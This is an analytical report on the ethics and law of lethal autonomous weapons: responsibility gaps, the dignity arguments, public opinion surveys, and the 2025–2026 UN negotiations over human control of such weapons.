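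The search for an abducted child is the main exception, because its purpose is to identify a specific person. It is also the easiest case to limit. The list has one face instead of 10,000, so false alerts should be extremely rare, and police can delete the list when they find the child.

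## Responsibility for a robot's violence and the dignity of its targets

Many objections to autonomous weapons are about mistakes that better software might prevent, such as shooting a shopkeeper or failing to recognize a surrender. Two moral arguments would apply even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. One is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon caused. The other is that letting software decide who should die denies the victim's worth.

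### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article that shares its title with Article 36's later policy paper, imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should face trial instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

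1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers cannot justly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. Neither can the commander who sends it into action.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

When no person is responsible for a robot's violence, philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) still counts the argument from this gap among the most popular in-principle objections to autonomous weapons.

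Sparrow defended the first premise partly by appealing to respect. He argued that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He also pointed out that courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. He accepted that an occasional accident may be nobody's fault, but he rejected weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

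Programmers are not responsible for what the weapon does, because they may have warned the army about its limits, or because it has learned to do things they could not predict. It is harder to rule out the commander, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow replies that a shell doesn't choose where to land. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, blaming the officer means punishing him for decisions he did not control. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. But a machine that suffered as people do would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so sending it to war would be no better morally than sending a soldier.

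He compared such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame. An army could still declare the commanding officer responsible, at the risk of punishing him unfairly.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines far more independent than today's ground robots. He accepted that existing autonomous weapons resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray. On his account, a sentry gun that fires at anything warm therefore creates no responsibility gap, because the officer who switches it on is responsible for what it does.

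### Is there really a gap?

Comparing weapons with other engineered things makes the first premise look weaker. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, begin with a bridge designed to withstand specified loads and weather. If a flood expected once in 300 years brings it down, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building every bridge to survive such a flood would waste money needed elsewhere. But the builder is to blame if the bridge falls because he put too much sand in the concrete.

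Under one proposal, regulators are responsible for setting the required reliability of a robot, engineers for achieving it, and commanders for keeping the robot within its limits. Even if all of them do their jobs, the robot might still attack, say, one civilian for every hundred fighters, and nobody would be to blame.

Using robots would be unfair if it protected soldiers by shifting the danger onto civilians. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would halve everyone's risk, so about 20 would die. Another would reduce the deaths to 11 but make a million people five times as likely to die. Those million people could reasonably object to the second policy, even though it would save more lives. Simpson and Müller therefore require robots to leave the other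 side's civilians safer than an all-human army would, and as safe as the technology allows.

An army could appear to meet this condition while killing more civilians. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill one civilian in every 1,000 patrols and robots one in every 2,000. If robots make patrols so cheap and so safe for soldiers that the army sends three times as many, these deaths rise by half. A failure rate also differs from a flood because somebody chose to accept it. That person may deserve no blame, but can still explain the choice to a victim's family. Simpson and Müller come close to this view when they say a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect without being to blame for selling the drug.

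Robillard's objection bears on the second premise. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the decisions are not genuine, they result from choices people made when they designed, tested and bought the weapon. But hundreds of people may have contributed, each of them very little. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes collective responsibility for such cases, but would still prohibit weapons that operate with no human supervision, even if someone could be held responsible for them.

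The third premise has attracted the most criticism. Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They argue that Joseph Kony, who abducted and armed children for the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the deaths those children caused. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets him drive alone, they argue, is responsible too. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a commander, who controls whether to activate the weapon and can foresee that it may make errors. Miller, writing for the Dutch research centre HCSS (2025), adds that politicians and commanders who knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm, even if they cannot be held legally liable. Wood (2024) thinks that in almost every case some human will obviously be responsible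 for the decision to deploy the weapon.

These critics are right that a commander must answer for choosing to activate a weapon. But he answers for taking a risk, which is usually a lesser wrong than killing prisoners on purpose. Knowing that a weapon may sometimes go wrong is also different from foreseeing a particular killing, just as a motorist who knows that cars kill people is not to blame for every crash. If the commander was careful, he may deserve little blame for a killing that would have been murder if a soldier had done it. This mismatch between the gravity of the killing and the commander's blame is what remains of Sparrow's gap, and it grows as the weapon becomes more capable and better tested.

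Few philosophers question the fourth premise. Chomanski describes a nearly universal view that holding machines responsible makes little sense, although The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges it. If punishment is meant to change behaviour, it might suit a sufficiently advanced machine. Punishing today's ground robots would just mean repairing or retraining them, which would give a grieving family little.

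Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace part of the disagreement over responsibility gaps to disputes older than robots about what responsibility is, including how much weight to give to feelings such as resentment. Someone who thinks responsibility means paying compensation and fixing the problem will find no gap in cases where someone who wants a wrongdoer to resent will find a large one.

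Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does. This would give the officer a strong reason to insist on testing. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and a court should not convict an innocent volunteer.

### A death at the checkpoint

Suppose the gun at the imaginary checkpoint is in the veto setting, with its five-second delay. A woman whose car has broken down walks over the painted line to ask for help. The operator is dealing with another alert and presses the veto half a second too late, so the gun kills her. Two nights earlier he had stopped it just before it fired at a boy. He reported this, but the officer in charge left the setting unchanged.

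A court would probably not convict the operator of a war crime, because he didn't intend to kill a civilian and he tried to stop the gun. A military court might still charge him with neglecting his duty.

The officer is in a weaker position because he activated a weapon that could not tell civilians from attackers, and the report about the boy had warned him. He might be guilty of launching an indiscriminate attack, depending on the state of mind the court requires. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent, and knowing that a death is possible isn't enough.

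*Command responsibility* fits this case poorly, though it looks like the obvious solution. The doctrine makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces it from the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities, to Article 86 of Additional Protocol I.

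Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. An armed robot can't commit one, and its operator probably hasn't. An officer can switch the robot off but can't discipline it or refer it to a prosecutor. Oimann's *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* examines whether rules for relations between people can apply to a machine at all.

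The doctrine could still apply one level higher. If the officer committed a crime by leaving the gun in the veto setting, a brigade commander who had read the report about the boy and did nothing might be responsible for failing to stop the officer. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) claims that no single actor can definitively be held responsible when machine, developers and operators share the decisions. Sharing decisions does make guilt harder to prove, but the claim goes too far for this case, because one identifiable officer chose the setting and had received a warning.

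*State responsibility* avoids the problem of intent. A state answers for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation, whether or not any soldier is guilty of a crime. The army's failure to take precautions would be enough here. But the woman's family would have trouble obtaining reparation, since foreign courts usually cannot hear claims against a state for what its armed forces do in war. Governments sometimes pay families without admitting fault, but the payment does not give relatives the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve.

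If police had installed the same gun, human rights law would require an independent investigation. A police force can also discipline officers for carelessness that falls short of a crime, often on a lower standard of proof, so it could dismiss the commander who kept the five-second delay. The operator might have broken no rule, since he was using the equipment as instructed. In the United States, the family could sue the city if the city's policy or a serious failure of training had caused the death. Such a suit is particularly useful here because the fault lay mostly in how the gun was set up.

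### The operator as a crumple zone

An inquiry into the woman's death might still focus on the operator. The gun's records would show that it alerted him and that he did not use his veto in time, and his commanders would have good reason to stop the inquiry there.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest the system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame although a light on their panel had misled them about a valve.

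A later case resembles the checkpoint more closely. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software didn't identify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but federal investigators criticised the company for doing too little to keep its drivers alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

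Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls people "cooked apples" if they lose awareness of events and the ability to act because a system has reduced their role. Unlike the "bad apples" who commit crimes knowingly, they are not responsible for their decisions. Sparrow saw the same problem in a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft because software has displayed it as hostile.

A rule that only requires a person to be present could therefore make matters worse. The army would have somebody to blame and less reason to lengthen the delay or move the gun, and the people crossing the line would be no safer. The "tracing" condition also requires the person to understand what the system can do, but that is not enough without time to act. Accountability wording in a UN text would have the same weakness if it assigned responsibility without requiring control.

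Investigators could check whether the operator had real control by showing the same alerts to ten other trained operators. If eight of them also reacted too late, the main fault would lie with whoever chose the delay and the workload. An army could require that officer to accept responsibility for both in writing before switching the gun on. The same test would help a remote operator who fired at a civilian because the picture was poor or late, even though he pulled the trigger himself.

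### Death by algorithm

The dignity argument applies even when the weapon kills a lawful target and everyone knows who is responsible. In one version, *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automatic process, because a killing is legitimate only if a human has considered whether it is justified. He drew on the right to a fair trial. A defendant is entitled to have a person consider the case, and could object to an automatic verdict even if the software convicted fewer innocent people than judges do.

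Christof Heyns, who also warned about police robots, believed that death by algorithm reduces people to targets. A human who decides whether to kill can recognise the victim as a unique person and may spare him. Software only checks whether sensor readings fit a category. If it makes the decision, nobody who understands what a life is worth or what it means to end one has decided that this person should die.

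### Artillery, landmines and hatred

Artillery is a difficult case for this view because gunners often kill soldiers they never see, and nobody considers each of those soldiers as a unique person. If dignity requires such consideration, most modern warfare violates it.

Defenders can instead require only that somebody judge the particular attack, as the gunners' commander does. But that weaker requirement would also allow an autonomous weapon to operate briefly over one trench, and it offers little to the soldiers killed there, since nobody thought about any of them individually.

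Landmines fit the dignity argument better. When a mine kills someone, nobody has chosen that victim, and Sparrow thinks that using mines shows "a profound disrespect for the value of an individual human life". Supporters of the argument can accept that mines are wrong for the same reason. The 1997 ban is weak evidence that states agree, because the campaign for it focused on mines that maimed civilians long after the fighting ended. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

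A human decision to kill doesn't guarantee respect for the victim. A militiaman who murders a neighbour out of ethnic hatred has chosen his victim personally, which is surely a worse insult than anything a sensor could inflict. Asaro and Heyns can reply that a human decision is necessary for respect but not sufficient, since the militiaman could have relented and others can condemn him because he didn't. This is reasonable, but the chance of mercy is worth little if the person deciding has three seconds or strict orders to fire.

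Requiring a human decision for the sake of dignity might also lead to more deaths. If autonomous guns would wrongly kill six civilians a year and remotely operated guns would kill ten, the requirement would mean accepting four more deaths. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that responsibility must stay with people, but that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also do wrong. Defenders of dignity might compare their rule to the ban on torture, which most of them would keep even if torture sometimes saved lives. But torture is a deliberate assault on a helpless person, and it is much less certain that a quick death from an autonomous weapon wrongs a fighter more than the same death from a shell.

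The dignity argument therefore supports a strong preference for human decisions, but it is too weak to outweigh a large, proven reduction in civilian deaths. Nobody has proved such a reduction for ground robots in towns. Remote operation already protects soldiers there, so armies seldom have to choose between keeping decisions in human hands and saving civilian lives.

### Does remote operation respect the target?

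An operator who watches a man through a camera, considers whether to shoot him and presses the trigger has made the human decision that Asaro and Heyns ask for. Distance doesn't change that, since snipers and pilots also kill from far away. Some critics think killing through a screen feels like a game and makes operators callous. If so, operators need better training and supervision, but this objection is different from Asaro and Heyns's because no algorithm has chosen the victim.

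Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military system doesn't always apply to another. A remotely fired gun with no targeting software may look identical from the street to one that marks suspects in red. But if the operator of the second gun only confirms the software's choice, the target dies because of a classification. The dignity argument therefore applies to remote operation only when the operator no longer decides whom to shoot.

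The argument is probably strongest in policing, where the law already requires officers to judge each person individually.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys show that many people dislike autonomous weapons, though their answers depend on how the question is asked. When Ipsos polled 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2020 and 2021, about three in five people opposed using them. Most opponents said allowing machines to kill crosses a moral line. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 study that Americans became more supportive when told that other countries were developing such weapons.

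For a newer study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

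| Country | AI identifies possible air-strike targets | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
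| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the true midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. (The study gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would be correct for a scale starting at 0.) People thus agreed strongly with a principle but, on average, mildly accepted a weapon that seems to violate it.

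The wording of the questions may explain part of this. "Defence system" sounds protective, and "enemy units on the battlefield" could mean tanks or missiles with no civilians nearby. None of the questions were about a gun on a shopping street or a police robot.

The averages may also overstate support because they leave out people who chose "cannot assess", whose share ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to rate none of the six uses. Among those who did answer, believing that AI benefits society in general was the best predictor of support for the autonomous system. Principled opposition predicted lower support, but the association was about a quarter as strong.

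### Does public opinion count in law?

The *Martens clause*, included in treaties on war since 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Additional Protocol II contains a version for internal conflicts. Human Rights Watch has argued that opposition to autonomous weapons shows what public conscience demands.

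Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology. Yet the court did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance, despite decades of public opposition and many critical UN resolutions. Polls about autonomous weapons are therefore unlikely to persuade a court that those weapons are always unlawful.

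"Conscience" also suggests a considered moral judgement, and a quick rating of an unfamiliar weapon may express only a general feeling about technology. Agreement with the principle of human control is better evidence, because it was strong in all nine countries, including China. That agreement could help persuade states to write a treaty, or support a stricter reading of an unclear existing rule. But campaigners who cite the earlier poll must also accept the newer finding that many people will tolerate an autonomous weapon when it is described as defence.

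Jungherr and colleagues did not survey any country with active fighting on its territory, but the people most likely to encounter an armed robot live in such places or under occupation. A measure of public conscience that excludes them mostly reflects the views of people whose own armies would use the weapons.

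## What states have said and agreed at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding list of elements for a future instrument. In November they gave themselves two more years to write that instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. The texts concern war, so they do not cover policing. They also exclude robots whose weapons a person aims and fires.

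### A treaty for wars, not riots

The talks take place under the CCW, which has 128 member states. Most of the convention's rules about weapons are in its protocols, which states can join separately. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the subjects they cover. A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

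CCW states decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single government objects. This keeps the countries that build autonomous weapons in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. It also encourages wording that each government can interpret differently.

Article 1 originally applied the treaty to wars between states, including occupations, and to some wars of national liberation. In 2001, states amended it to add civil wars, for countries that accept the amendment. The new text excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The treaty therefore doesn't apply to the Dallas police bomb, or to gang violence below the threshold of armed conflict.

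Under Article 1, whether the treaty applies depends more on the situation than on what the soldiers are doing. The treaty arguably covers the army's turret in Hebron even when soldiers are only keeping order, because the town is under occupation. It does not cover an identical turret above a protest in a country at peace.

The amended Article 1 allows any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 to set its own scope, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons could cover policing if every state agreed.

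### From expert meetings to a draft

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, and states then created the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles. They affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but they don't specify how much control people need. The group's 2023 report was more practical. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and to train operators.

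Later in 2023, states gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments with opposite aims could work on the same document. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings and kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented.

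### Which weapons the December 2025 draft covers

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), dated 18 December, is the fullest version from before the final negotiations. Agreement on it was provisional because the group had decided that nothing was final until everything was.

The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination must be able to perform three tasks with no operator stepping in: identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it. Three notes follow:

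- A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets.
- A system still counts if an army can use it without killing anyone, for example to injure people or destroy objects.
- States may change the description later and may exclude certain types of system.

A remotely fired machine gun falls outside this description because its operator does all three tasks. A gun that waits for the operator to approve its choice also falls outside, since it can't engage anyone alone. In its veto setting, the gun at the imaginary checkpoint falls inside, because it identifies, selects and shoots if the operator does nothing. Under the first note, the officer can't argue that he chose the targets himself by having the line painted.

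The draft therefore covers only Levels 4 and 5 of Sharkey's five-level scale. It does not address a remote operator who fires at a blurred figure, or a soldier who shoots because a robot has put a red mark on his map.

The word "functionally", which the chair added in December, extends the description to machines that work together without being attached. If a robot dog picked a man out of a crowd and an automatic turret across the street shot him, the two could count as one system.

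### The dispute over "identify"

The draft before the group in September 2025 listed only two functions, selecting and engaging targets. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the peace organisation WILPF, describes the choice of functions as one of that week's most debated issues. In December the chair restored "identify", as *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recounts, and added the note about target parameters.

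Adding a task narrows the category, because a weapon must now perform all three to fall within it. A government could argue that whoever wrote the target profile had already identified the targets, so the weapon only selects and engages them. The note about parameters rules out that argument.

The December draft leaves another loophole because it doesn't define "identify". Suppose a checkpoint gun fires at any movement across a line, without software that recognises people. Its maker could argue that it only detects motion and, like a landmine, identifies nothing. The gun would then escape the rules, although it is more dangerous to a lost driver than one that can tell a person from a dog. States could close the loophole by defining "identify" to include any use of sensor readings to find a target.

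### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular humanitarian law. The phrase includes both "judgement", which the United States prefers, and "control", which campaigners and many governments prefer.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that the combined phrase was new, that humanitarian law did not require it, and that states already disagreed about what such terms meant. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and practical measures instead. The complaint about vagueness applies equally to the United States' own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

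In the draft, human control is a means of obeying the law. A government confident that its weapon obeys the law could therefore claim that the weapon needs little human control. Asaro and Heyns think a human decision matters even when a machine would make no mistakes. Almost nothing in the draft supports that view except a request for "due regard for ethical considerations".

The draft then lists measures that states *should* take. The following table applies them to the checkpoint in the veto setting.

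| Measure in the draft | Effect at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | The officer could do this once, when he switches the gun on |
| Limit the types of target | The gun might fire only at vehicles, but lost drivers are in vehicles |
| Limit the duration | Fewer people cross in an hour than in a shift, but the officer can renew the hour |
| Limit the area | The line is already tiny, and people come to it |
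| Limit the number of engagements | The gun stops after one attack until a person restarts it |
| Stop the system from changing its mission by itself | The line stays where the officer put it, even if that is a bad place |
| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-deactivation | The operator has five seconds |
| Keep to a defined perimeter and to military objects | A person is not an object, so the gun might have to stop targeting people |

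If two people stray over the line each hour and the operator vetoes half the attacks in time, the gun attacks eight people in an eight-hour shift. A one-hour limit reduces that number to one, as long as the officer doesn't start another hour. A limit of one engagement also reduces it to one, and somebody has to look at the body before the gun can fire again. The engagement limit is probably the most useful of the four limits on scale in a busy street. A limit on area does far more for a weapon that flies or drives around in search of targets.

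None of these limits would save the first lost driver, though the restriction to military objects might. It comes close to the ICRC's proposal to forbid autonomous weapons that target people. But it is only a recommendation ("should"), and an army could argue that "objects" was used loosely to mean "objectives", which can include fighters.

The draft's prohibitions are more strongly worded but add less. They forbid inherently indiscriminate weapons, attacks on civilians, and the use of a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The officer could argue that he does anticipate the effects, because anyone who crosses will be shot. The principle of distinction is the greater obstacle for him, but it already bound him before the draft. The draft also does not specify whether he must judge each person separately.

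### The night of 4–5 September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the Thursday, in den Bosch circulated a revised report without the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. (Speech-recognition software produces these transcripts, and they are not official records.)

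On Friday evening he suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past midnight and still officially end on time. They adopted the report by consensus early on Saturday.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that American and Russian opposition had prolonged the talks, and that the United States wanted more flexible wording on human judgment. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours of negotiation. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that Austria's delegate made a similar complaint the following week, when states met to prepare the November conference, blaming a few delegations for late changes, some of them fundamental.

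The table compares the December draft with how the chair and several delegations described the adopted report at that meeting. The entries on excluded weapons and on switching a weapon off come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |
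| Purpose of the human role | Compliance with international law, in particular humanitarian law | Compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict |
| Weapons outside the description | None named | Those for which people decide the specific target and the time of the attack |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Absent |
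| Legal review of modified weapons | States should conduct one | Left for later talks |
| Switching the weapon off | "In a timely manner", or by a built-in mechanism | Where feasible |

The word "indirectly", which comes from Italy's account, may turn out to be the most important change. A commander who plans a patrol and sets the gun's limits could claim to control the gun indirectly, much as the Dutch "wider loop" allows, while an operator who sees each target controls it directly. If either kind of control is enough, the report doesn't require an operator to see each target, even in a crowded market.

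Human Rights Watch published its own list of what the group removed, and most of it stands up.

*Design and development.* The chair announced the removal of the paragraph on manufacture, but he told states that the report still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life, not only the moment of use.

Panama confirmed and regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes ethical standards as one of the concerns in the March session.

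Human Rights Watch reads the chair's summary as narrowing international law to humanitarian law only, which seems slightly overstated. Under the summary, the human role has to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which in the ICRC's view includes human rights law. But governments that deny that human rights law applies in war will read the phrase as Human Rights Watch does.

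The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" do not appear in the December draft, so the comparison must be with a later version. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from June and July 2026. The chair said that the adopted report requires states to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. That requirement keeps some of the idea of predictability, but it would be less useful to an investigator who needed to trace why a robot had fired.

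It is less certain whether other elements were removed. France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission among the missing elements. The summary in 日本時事新聞 mentions limits on the scale of an operation, types of target, duration and area, but not on the number of engagements. The newspaper may have omitted that limit even if the text retains it. If the text no longer includes it, the measure that would have helped most at the checkpoint is gone.

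### What a weapon is capable of doing

A few hours before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood its description of these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. A weapon's intended purpose and main function are irrelevant, and the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none.

This matters for armed ground robots because many of them can switch between modes. A sentry gun's level on Sharkey's scale changes with its setting, but on the chair's reading, a gun that can fire by itself is always an autonomous weapon, even while a soldier aims and fires it by hand. A manufacturer can't avoid that description by advertising the gun as defensive or remotely operated.

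He also explained the exception for attacks in which people choose the target. They may choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that they have identified themselves, but the exception does not cover a category within which the machine makes its own choice. If soldiers see three gunmen on a roof and order the robot to attack those three now, they have chosen a specific group. If they tell it to attack armed men in the street, they have given it a category, and the robot is an autonomous weapon.

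Software makes "capable" hard to apply. Suppose a robot has a motorised turret, a thermal camera and a program that tracks people, and its maker has disabled automatic firing with a setting that a technician could change in an afternoon. Counting it as capable would also bring in many remotely operated robots, but excluding it would let an army buy such robots as remote weapons and change the setting when a war starts. The chair's explanation doesn't settle this. The safer rule would be to count the robot as capable unless its maker has made automatic firing difficult to enable, which would place little burden on an army that has no plans to use it.

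Nobody objected when the chair finished reading. Only Türkiye asked to speak, and its delegate began by saying she would not discuss the description. But an understanding that a chair reads aloud has less weight than the text, and governments may later remember it differently. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on this result, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?"

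### For and against binding rules

After the report, the main dispute was over what to do with it. Austria wanted immediate negotiations on a protocol, arguing that technology was moving too fast for more discussion and that a "myriad" of national interpretations could undermine international law. The ICRC also wanted a protocol. In August it had asked states not to weaken the description or the prohibitions. By November it was pointing out that the group had merely confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, and that the final text left out a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also wants the ban on weapons that target people.

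In a working paper on 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the United States argued for voluntary guidelines instead of new legal limits. It said that guidelines are easier to revise as technology changes, and that states can apply them at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use it properly, and that nobody has shown that new legal limits are necessary.

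The point about revision is reasonable for technical matters, such as how to test a sensor. It is weaker on whether a machine may choose which people to kill, because better cameras would do little to change the answer. States can also revise treaties, though slowly. CCW states amended their rules on mines in 1996 and the scope of the whole convention in 2001. A government can adopt a guideline within a week, but it can also drop it that quickly.

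*Russia* sees no convincing reason for new restrictions either, and expects autonomous weapons to help armies comply with humanitarian law. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide on the "forms and methods". An army occupying a town would then decide for itself how much human control its robots needed, and outsiders would have little basis for accusing it of exercising too little.

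Türkiye joined the consensus in September with a long list of reservations. Its delegate said that the word "must" in the report refers only to duties a state already has, which for Türkiye do not include those in Additional Protocol I. In Türkiye's view, control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Türkiye also opposed using the report as a step towards a treaty.

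In a reservation particularly relevant to ground robots, Türkiye says it understands the report to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Hardly anybody objects to autonomous navigation, but self-protection is harder to accept if it includes shooting, because a parked robot may meet curious children and scrap collectors as well as attackers. An army might use "self-protection" to mean only that the robot drives away or sounds an alarm, but the statement doesn't rule out shooting.

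*Israel* also opposed a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which does not give Israel's reasons. In earlier years, Israeli diplomats had argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

*China*'s position is harder to classify. In September it welcomed the report and supported developing rules further by consensus. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, wholly without human control, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, then any weapon with an off switch, such as the checkpoint gun, is acceptable. China can therefore favour a ban in principle without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

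Other governments sought a compromise. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and voluntary rules. France was equally willing to negotiate or to settle for a mandate that everybody could accept. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology.

### 163 votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a draft resolution calling on CCW states to begin negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 gives the result as 163 in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

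Support for a treaty is probably narrower than that vote suggests, because a government can favour negotiating an instrument and still want it to be voluntary. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them CCW members. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two counts may use different criteria, but the increase in support is clear enough.

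The Assembly could also start its own treaty negotiations, and a majority could then adopt a text that no single government could block. States have gone outside the CCW before, to negotiate the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after the CCW had failed to produce either. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also opposed splitting the work.

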